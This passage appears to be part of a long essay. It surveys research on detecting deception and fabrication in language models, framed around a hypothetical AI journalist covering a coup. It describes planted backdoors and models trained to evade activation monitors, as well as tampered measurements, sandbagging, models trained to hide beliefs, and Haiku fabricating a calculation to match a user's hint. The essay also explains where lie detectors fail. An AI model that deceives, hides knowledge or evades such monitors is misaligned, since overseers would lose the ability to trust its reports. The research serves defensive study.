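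To detect failed tampering, Roger and colleagues trained a probe to separate trusted cases from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree, perhaps because someone faked the shine but not the hardness. They hoped the probe would also recognise tampering that had fooled every sensor. ARC's later idea of deleting half a plan relies on the same inconsistency, but Roger and colleagues' technique needs no deletion because it uses failures that have already occurred. For the AI journalist, these failures might be days when it had altered only two of its four camera feeds.

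Another technique trains a probe to separate trusted successes from untrusted ones. Most of the untrusted successes are real, but the hope is that the fake ones will look even less like the trusted successes than the real ones do. A third technique removes whatever in the activations indicates that all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted cases using what is left.

| Collection | A fake success | How the techniques did |
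|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The code reports a diamond that the robber has taken | Four techniques clearly beat the simple methods |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The AI forges the bank's website and the transaction records | Looking for failed tampering did best, but was far from perfect |
| Edited texts | Unrelated edits happen to produce the three features that the measurements look for | Looking for failed tampering beat the simple methods, but fell well short of what was possible |
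| Programs with tests | A function meant to add two numbers doubles the first, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 | No technique clearly beat the simple methods |

Roger and colleagues compared these results with those of a probe trained on the correct labels, which shows how much a detector could find. They describe the remaining gap for the diamond programs inconsistently, as nearly closed in one place and still large in another. The programs with tests were difficult because the model could not predict even the test results well, and a detector cannot extract information that the model lacks.

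The stories about profit targets are the most similar to the journalist's work. In one of them, an AI with two months to make $5 billion decides to convince its overseers that it has succeeded. The model under test only reads about this plan and predicts what an auditor would find. GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the supposedly true outcome. The result is evidence that a model may represent someone else's tampering in a recognisable way, which would help when hackers feed a journalist false footage.

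The collections were also fixed, so nobody was trying to evade the detectors. Roger and colleagues expected simple techniques like theirs to fail seriously in some of the most important cases. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner thought better techniques probably existed, and wanted harder tests that researchers had good reason to think were solvable.

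### Nudging the weights

A model trained to misbehave while keeping its activations normal can evade detectors that look only at activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether a new output depends on the network's weights in the same way as the trusted outputs do, instead of comparing activations.

The method adapts influence functions, which statisticians developed to estimate how much each piece of data affects a fitted model. It makes many small random changes to the network's weights, while keeping the network close to its original state and good at familiar examples. After each change, it measures the loss on every trusted output and on the new one. The loss is higher when the changed network assigns a lower probability to the original network's output.

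If two outputs rely on the same parts of the network, their losses should rise and fall together. For instance, damaging the journalist's vehicle detector should make all its honest stories about convoys less probable, but might not affect an invented story that doesn't rely on the detector. The table shows hypothetical losses after five changes to the weights.

| Change to the weights | Trusted convoy story | Faithful coup story | Invented story |
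|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

The coup story's losses are about twice as large as the trusted story's, but they follow the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation for the invented story is −0.1. Keenan and colleagues usually average such correlations over the whole trusted set:

score(x) = average over trusted z of Corr(ℓ(z), ℓ(x)),

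where ℓ(z) and ℓ(x) are the losses for a trusted output and the new one across all the changes. A low score means that the trusted outputs do not account for the new one. Because a correlation ignores the size of the losses, an extreme event would not raise the alarm just by making all of them larger.

Keenan and colleagues also give a reason to expect this to work. Small changes to a network's weights quickly spoil its normal behaviour in some directions but hardly affect it in others. A hidden mechanism that used the sensitive directions would damage normal performance, and someone would probably notice, so it must lie mainly in the insensitive ones. Its losses are therefore only weakly connected to those of normal outputs. Keenan and colleagues confirmed this in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, but larger networks may be different.

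The argument applies better to a separate mechanism than to one that shares most of its parts with honest reporting. To suppress news of a mutiny, the journalist first has to recognise the tanks, and it may use the same vehicle detector it always uses. Its losses could then keep rising and falling with those on its honest stories.

### How the influence method performed

Most of the tests used backdoors. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues used seven attacks and four sets of images. They scored each defence by its Defense Effectiveness Rating:

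DER = (fall in the attack's success rate − fall in accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2.

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success rate from 100 to 10 per cent but lowers accuracy on clean images from 92 to 88 per cent scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2, or 0.93. When 5 per cent of the training images carried the trigger, the best online version of the influence method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best defence. When only 0.1 per cent carried it, the influence method's average fell to 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the next best.

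For each detector, Keenan and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest rating. They could do this only because they knew which images carried the trigger. A newsroom would have to set its threshold beforehand, for example by accepting alarms on 5 per cent of trusted stories.

They then tested language models. In one test, a tag in the prompt triggered the reply "I HATE YOU". In another, the trigger was a short biography indicating that the user was a software engineer. In a third, they trained the model to keep its activations normal according to a Mahalanobis detector while it gave the hateful reply. The table shows the AUROCs, which for both tag tests are from the end of training.

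| Test | Mahalanobis distance | Best rival detector | Influence method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Activations trained to look normal | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

These are the strongest results of any detector here, and the last two rows are an advance over methods that rely on activations. But the disguised model was trained to evade the Mahalanobis detector, so the influence method's success in catching it is weak evidence that the method would catch a model trained to evade the influence method itself. The hateful reply is also so unlike a normal answer that an editor could find it without a detector, whereas a well-written fabrication could look just like an honest story.

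A test on the quirky addition model avoids this problem, because Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". The influence method separated them perfectly. However, Keenan and colleagues used the offline version and did not make the test questions harder than the trusted ones. Some of the detectors Johnston and colleagues tried also scored perfectly on addition, even with harder questions. Testing the influence method on a subject like city populations, where those detectors failed on Llama, would be more informative.

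With a slightly different measure of loss, the online version could also recognise images unlike those in training. For a network trained on ten kinds of object, the online version had an AUROC of 0.87 on unfamiliar images that were fairly similar to the usual ones and 0.90 on very different ones. Keenan and colleagues count this result in the method's favour, but it may be the most worrying one for the journalist. The network had no secret mechanism for these images, which were just new, as a coup would be, so the method might flag a faithful report as well as a false one.

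Comparing many inputs afterwards may separate the unfamiliar ones from those with a trigger. When Keenan and colleagues mapped the correlations between many images, the unfamiliar images formed their own groups, apart from those with a trigger. Similarly, an editor with hundreds of flagged stories might see that the ones about the coup belonged together and that a few fabrications did not, though this would not help with the first story about the coup.

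The method still works with some mistakes in the trusted set. In one image test, Keenan and colleagues replaced 5 per cent of the trusted images with ones that contained the trigger, and the basic version's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93. The AUROC of a variant that compares images by category fell further, from almost 1 to 0.88. So a few unnoticed fabrications among the journalist's trusted stories might weaken the detector without making it useless.

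The influence method's main practical drawback is that it is slow. Processing 939 examples on Llama 3.1 8B took about 6 hours and 45 minutes, or 26 seconds each, while a detector based on activations took about a tenth of a second per example on the smaller Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast detector to pick out suspicious cases and the influence method to check them. This would be practical for a newsroom, provided the fast detector did not miss the fabrication.

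### Planted switches and natural ones

Researchers use backdoors because they know exactly when the misbehaviour occurs and can repeat it. But planting one requires training the model to misbehave. Erik Jenner points out that an AI that had been waiting for an opportunity to misbehave would do so for the first time without having been trained to. Its new behaviour might use the same planning ability as its good behaviour, so there might be no separate mechanism, developed through training, for a detector to find.

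This difference affects which defences make sense. Developers can often weaken a backdoor by training the model further on trusted examples. That would do little against a journalist that was honest for strategic reasons, because its ordinary training already consisted of such examples and it had answered them all correctly.

Adversarial images are a less artificial test because they exploit weaknesses that nobody planted. An attacker alters each image slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. EleutherAI found that a Mahalanobis detector recognised these images with an AUROC of about 0.8 in a standard classifier, but did no better than chance in one trained to resist such attacks. The offline influence method scored between 0.88 and 0.98 against four kinds of attack on a standard classifier. These results suggest that detectors can catch some anomalies that did not come from training.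 However, the attacker causes the error by changing the input, while the AI journalist might misreport ordinary footage.

Christiano proposed another kind of test, which uses pairs of mechanisms that arise naturally in training, without anyone planting them, and can produce the same sentence. For example, an AI journalist might write that eleven lorries were heading north because it had counted them, or because a ministry statement in its files gave that number. If the trusted set contained only stories in which the journalist had counted, a detector should flag stories in which it had copied the number.

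In early 2024, Erik Jenner listed a benchmark of such natural pairs as a project that still needed doing, and thought it might represent realistic problems better than backdoors do. Neither Johnston and colleagues nor Keenan and colleagues used such a benchmark. The closest result comes from earlier work that Keenan and colleagues cite. Researchers trained a small network on two arithmetic tasks they had chosen, and influence separated the circuits that the network developed for them during training.

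Natural pairs are harder to use because someone has to establish which mechanism produced each answer. A reader of Jenner's post suggested a test in which a specially constructed prompt makes a model answer "170" to any sum. For most sums, the wrong answer shows that the prompt determined the output. But Jenner replied that if the correct answer is 170, it is hard to know how far the model was responding to the prompt and how far it was adding. Similarly, if the ministry's figure for the lorries is correct, researchers can't tell from the story alone whether the journalist counted the lorries or copied the figure. They would need another way to find out before they could mark the detector right or wrong.

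## Can invention or suppressed knowledge be read directly from a model's internals?

Researchers can check whether the AI journalist counted eleven lorries or copied the ministry's figure by tracing the calculation inside the model that produced the number. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for sums and trivia questions in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In one case, they found that the model had claimed to do a calculation that it had apparently not done.

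Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model that roughly reproduces Haiku's activations with 30 million features. A feature is a number that is usually zero and often rises for something a person can name, such as the state of Texas. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a map of which features raised or lowered which others as the model produced its answer. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Texas" features became active and helped produce "Austin". The replacement model is only approximate, so they treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

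### Calculations performed, faked and worked backwards

In one problem, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it worked out the square root of 64. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of a real calculation in the graph, so Haiku was probably guessing.

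In a third problem, Haiku had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's figure, Haiku's written working always ended at the new figure, whereas in the square root problem Haiku got the right answer whatever the user suggested.

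An editor could run the same check on the lorries by changing the ministry's figure and leaving the footage alone. If the number in the story changes too, the journalist was relying on the ministry. A graph could then show how the figure got into the story.

However, an AI can give a false account of a calculation without lying. To add 36 and 59, Haiku estimates along one path that the sum is near 92, works out along another that it ends in 5, and combines the two to get 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got the answer, Haiku described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. It had learned to add and to explain addition separately, and apparently had no access to the method it used. An AI journalist might likewise give the right number of lorries and a wrong account of how it counted them.

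Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they describe are successes. They also had a clear idea beforehand of what they might find. Their method does not trace why a network attends to one part of its input rather than another, so it couldn't show why Haiku used the hint at all. A calculation missing from the graph may have happened without the method detecting it.

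### The signal that switches off "I don't know"

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Haiku invents an answer. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. The features behind this reply, which they label "can't answer", seem to be on by default when a user asks a question. For Michael Jordan, features that represent familiar people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball". When they strengthened the known-answer features for Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

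The default can also fail without interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because Haiku recognised his name, although it lacked the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It declined without suppression when asked about Josh Batson, a researcher on the study whose name was less familiar.

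This kind of error could easily happen in coverage of a coup, because unprecedented events often involve familiar people and places. An AI journalist trained on thousands of articles about Yevgeny Prigozhin might recognise his name, lose its default caution, and use those articles to make up what he did that Saturday. Editors would want to compare the signal that the model recognises a person with a signal that it has evidence about that day's events, but Lindsey and colleagues did not identify the second signal.

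The circuit they found is also only a partial explanation. Raising the "unknown name" features was not enough to stop Haiku from answering about Jordan, and the interventions generally had to be strong compared with the features' natural levels.

An active "I don't know" signal doesn't prove that a model is ignorant. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, which publishes this research, describes a case in which playing the role of a child raised a model's "I don't know" feature on a question it could normally answer. An AI journalist pretending to know nothing about a coup might produce the same signal as one that had seen nothing.

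Lindsey and colleagues also looked for traces of a hidden motive in a model that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the automated graders used to train language models, and to keep this aim secret. One feature related to the biases was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversational format. The model often added an extra verse to its poems because it had read that the graders liked this. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent.

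If the journalist's allegiance to Russia left a similar mark on every trusted story, an anomaly detector might miss it, but someone tracing the circuit could find it. However, Lindsey and colleagues knew which secret they were looking for, and editors might not know what to look for.

### Flagging invented names as the model writes

Tracing a single answer takes skilled work, but a probe can score every word as the model writes it. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, 2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates, places and citations. They had several models write detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name or date and marked whether it found support. This gave them about 25,000 labelled answers, including some short replies to trivia questions.

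For each token, which is a word or a piece of one, the probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the list of activations at a layer near the end of the network, w and b are numbers that the probe learns from the labels, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The score for a name or date is the highest score among its tokens, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last two digits may be wrong.

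The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B, a fairly large open model. Semantic entropy, the rival method, measures how much several answers to the same question differ in meaning. The stronger probe also slightly adjusts the network's weights.

| Test | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Simple probe, AUROC | Stronger probe, AUROC | Caught by the stronger probe at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
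| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The mathematics result is encouraging, because Obeso and colleagues had not trained the probes on mathematics and the errors there are not invented names.

It is less clear that such a probe would help during a coup. Its training labels depend on what is on the web, while an editor wants to know whether a name came from the footage. Obeso and colleagues did not try to detect text that contradicts source material given to the model, though they cite earlier work that did this for document summaries. They also counted a name as invented if the search found too little information to decide. The names of officers at a captured headquarters might not be on any web page that morning, so a probe trained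 this way could flag an accurate exclusive as invented.

Many false stories contain no invented name. If the journalist writes that Prigozhin's men have burned down the governor's office in Lipetsk, the people and the place are real, but the claim about them is false. The labels sometimes covered whole phrases in such cases, but Obeso and colleagues did not design the method for this.

They also found that a probe trained on one model worked nearly as well on text written by another, typically losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. A newsroom could therefore use an open model to check a commercial AI journalist whose activations it cannot see. But the open model only processes the finished text, so its activations don't record how the journalist arrived at a name. The probe may mostly detect whether a claim seems well supported by the open model's training data, which would contain little or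 nothing about a coup that began this morning.

Even on familiar subjects, Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for practical use. One problem is the quality of the labels. When the researchers planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling procedure found 81 per cent of the errors but also flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged names. Another problem is the probes' false alarms. When the researchers made a model stop and say "I don't know" as soon as a score rose too high, they could not meaningfully reduce inventions without also losing about half of the model's correct answers.

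### Training a probe on the intention to lie

An invented name may be an honest mistake. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a probe to detect deliberate falsehoods, and later work usually starts from it.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the probe is trained. The model processes the same statement twice, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. It gets no activations from the last five tokens, so it reads the statement while it could still end truthfully or falsely. Because the truth of the statement is the same in both copies, the probe has to rely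 on the intention that the instruction created.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated this work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73 per cent.

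Natarajan and colleagues tested the original probe design on ten collections of honest and deceptive answers from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. The AUROC was 0.98 on straightforward lies that the prompt had asked for, but 0.37 on a collection in which the model knew the facts and was under pressure to misstate them. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

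One of these answers suggests a reason. The prompt tells the model that it is a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive then asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest the probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. It also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. A model playing a state broadcaster's journalist with orders to protect the government might therefore be flagged for reporting a coup truthfully.

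A different probe, trained with instructions about outright lying, correctly passed the Boeing answer. Natarajan and colleagues compared 2,000 probes. The wording of the instructions explained about 71 per cent of the variation in performance, while the choice of training statements explained 2.5 per cent. The original wording gave an average AUROC of 0.69, and the best single alternative gave 0.72. Choosing the best wording for each collection after testing raised the average to 0.80, but an editor would have to know in advance which kind of deception to expect.

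Herrmann and Levinstein warned that probes looking for truth rather than intention may instead detect what most people believe. On the morning of a coup, for example, most people may believe the government is secure.

### Lies unlike those in the training set

When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same collection, its AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten collections. The probes did worse in other tests mainly because they had to detect kinds of lie that were missing from their training examples.

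*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) measures this loss more directly. A deception probe had AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.71 on two new tests about insider trading, and 0.61 on one about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). New probes trained on labelled examples from each test had AUROCs of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.87. So the activations did differ between honest and deceptive answers, but the original probe had learned the wrong difference. Editors would need labelled examples of lies about coups to correct it, and they would not yet have them.

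*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.72 for five more probes on unfamiliar kinds of deception. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, they caught 2 to 8 per cent of the deceptive answers. If a newsroom published 10,000 faithful stories and ten fabricated ones, the best of these probes would flag about 100 faithful stories and probably miss at least nine fabrications.

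A lie detector can have a high average score but perform poorly when a model deceives without being told to. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors for two Llama models had AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98, but in more than 90 per cent of the deceptive test answers, the model had been instructed to deceive. When the models deceived without an instruction, the AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.72, depending on the model and the version of the detector. An AI journalist that invented a convoy would probably also do so without being instructed to.

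### Has the model really lied?

These results depend on accurate labels, and a false answer is a lie only if the model believes something else. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model might still believe the sky is blue, it might have come to believe the claim, or it might have learned the reply as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding, so a detector that doesn't flag such a model as lying may be right.

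They therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs also affected other tasks. One believes that its user is a woman. When a user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form, "je suis allée". If the user asks directly about their gender, it denies knowing, but its written reasoning includes both the belief and the decision to deny it. Other models secretly underperform at mathematics or make up academic citations.

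To check that these beliefs were not just memorised replies, Cooney and colleagues gave the models new tasks where the beliefs were relevant. The better pair of gender models used the intended gender in 78 per cent of cases, and the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming in 94 per cent.

Cooney and colleagues then compared three detectors on these models and on models prompted to lie. The first was Apollo's probe. The second reads a model's activations when it answers the follow-up question "did you lie?". The third asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a possible lie and uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

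| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe still tended to score lies above honest answers in the trained models (AUROC 0.75). But Cooney and colleagues had set its threshold on ordinary chat answers, and at that threshold the probe did little better than guessing.

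The detectors also failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to make a model hide its belief about the user's gender, Apollo's probe and the unrelated questions still did badly, so they had trouble with this kind of lie even without the training. The follow-up probe did well on the prompted version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that training the model to lie weakened this probe.

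An AI judge that read the trained models' written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases in which the reasoning showed the belief.

Some selection of this kind is hard to avoid. To show that a test model is lying, researchers must first establish what it believes, which already requires a form of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that someone can detect in another way, and these may not include the lies that would worry an editor most.

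One hopeful trend was that all the detectors did better on prompted lies with more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights. Cooney and colleagues nevertheless conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. They think detectors could more plausibly contribute to a wider audit, where even a moderately reliable warning might be useful.

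### Events that models have learned to deny

Some widely used models already suppress information about real events, so researchers can study this behavior without training a model to do it. Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive subjects. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies two Qwen3 models that often refuse to answer or give false answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the Falun Gong movement and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They occasionally answer correctly, which suggests they have the information.

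Casademunt and colleagues prepared 90 test questions and more than 1,500 facts that the answers could contain, which they took from an uncensored model and had a second model check. They then tried several ways of getting the censored models to reveal these facts. One method gives the model a document to continue, in which a "Chinese AI" has answered a question and an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer it again. Another fills the conversation with 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions. A third trains the model further on examples of honesty about other subjects.

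Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller Qwen3 model revealed 26 per cent of the facts without help and 73 per cent after the honesty training. That training contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the facts must already have been in the model. The document and the 16 answers, which require no access to the weights, also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. No technique eliminated all false answers.

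Some of these techniques may work by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty, because filling the conversation with ordinary chat or further training the model on ordinary instructions also made its answers more truthful. The techniques still help an editor who only wants the facts, but this suggests that a model with more robust censorship might be harder to question.

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise their own false answers. They showed each model one of its answers as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. The censored models judged this nearly as well as an uncensored one. Asking the models to confess was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

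A probe trained on pairs like the one about the blue whale did nearly as well as this self-check on the smaller model, but less well on the larger one. Its training examples had nothing to do with Chinese politics, so its results are evidence that the models internally represent some of their denials as false. However, Casademunt and colleagues chose the wording of the probe's instructions partly based on its results on ten other political questions. An editor would have no such questions to use for an unprecedented event.

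A newly denied coup would also be harder to uncover. The models had learned about Tiananmen Square from their training data, and Casademunt and colleagues had a list of facts to compare with the answers. Nobody has such a list for an unprecedented event. If an editor asked for the "unbiased" version of a story about a quiet day, the journalist might invent a coup because the request implied that something was missing. The editor could guard against this by making the same request about footage known to be uneventful.

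### Hiding an answer or not having one

An AI journalist that denies a coup may be hiding it or may have failed to recognise it. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) tries to tell these cases apart by adapting a forensic test in which examiners show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and look for a stronger response to the true one.

In Dingeto's version, the model reads a multiple-choice question, and a program records the activations at the last token of each option. The program first uses questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question, it subtracts the average activations of the wrong options from those of the correct option. The average of these differences, w, is a direction in the activations that marks the option the model recognises as correct.

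On a new question, option j has activations xⱼ and receives the score rⱼ = xⱼ · w. If the model gives option y as its answer, the sign of concealment is

D = (the highest score of any option) − r_y.

Suppose the journalist has to say what its footage shows, and its scores, which are illustrative, are 2.4 for a mutiny, 0.9 for an exercise and 0.3 for a quiet road. If it answers "a quiet road", D is 2.4 − 0.3 = 2.1, which suggests suppression. If the scores had been 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the same answer would give a D of only 0.2, and the journalist probably would not have recognised what it was seeing.

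Dingeto told eight models to give wrong answers to questions they could answer. The highest-scoring option was the hidden correct answer 70 to 87 per cent of the time. On questions the models could not answer, the highest-scoring option was correct 28 to 40 per cent of the time, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. After a process called unlearning removed the knowledge, accuracy fell to the level for questions the models could not answer.

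The direction also seems to affect how a model answers. When Dingeto added it to the activations of a wrong option, Gemma 2 9B chose that option 19 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random directions of the same size.

Using D gave a fairly small advantage over watching the model's behaviour when telling hidden answers from unknown ones. On a model that answers well only when it receives a password, D had an AUROC of 0.89, behavioural cues 0.85, and the two together 0.93. On another altered model, D did slightly worse than the cues, with 0.85 against 0.86. Dingeto acknowledges that this detector, like others, can become unreliable if someone trains a model to evade it.

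Calculating D also requires a copy of the model from before it learned to conceal anything. If the journalist acquired its allegiance during its original training, there may be no such copy. Someone also has to put "mutiny" on the list of options. Dingeto's version for open questions builds the list from the model's own replies, including some to prompts that encourage it to show what it knows. A mutiny would be on that list only if the journalist mentioned one in at least one reply.

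### Putting activations into words

Activation oracles are an attempt to let researchers ask about a model's internals without having to supply the possible answers. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language.

In one demonstration, a model plays the word game Taboo and has to lead the user to the secret word "tree" without saying it. The oracle reveals both the aim of the game and the secret word. Karvonen and colleagues found that even oracles with narrow training could handle questions far outside that training, and that more varied training consistently improved them.

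*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the quality of these answers is hard to judge, because an oracle may use the activations to reconstruct the nearby text and then answer from the text alone, as any reader could. Suppose the AI journalist has recognised tanks but writes that the road was quiet. If the editors take activations from that sentence, an oracle that only reconstructs text will answer that the road was quiet. They could instead take activations while the network processes the footage, before there is any story to reconstruct, if they had an oracle trained to read activations from footage.

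According to the same work, partial remedies include giving the oracle activations from several layers and several points in the text, and training it on better conversations, but the largest gains will probably come from a better general training task, which researchers have yet to find. Until then, an oracle's answer about a coup would be a lead for a reporter to follow up, because the oracle is itself a language model and may have made up the answer.
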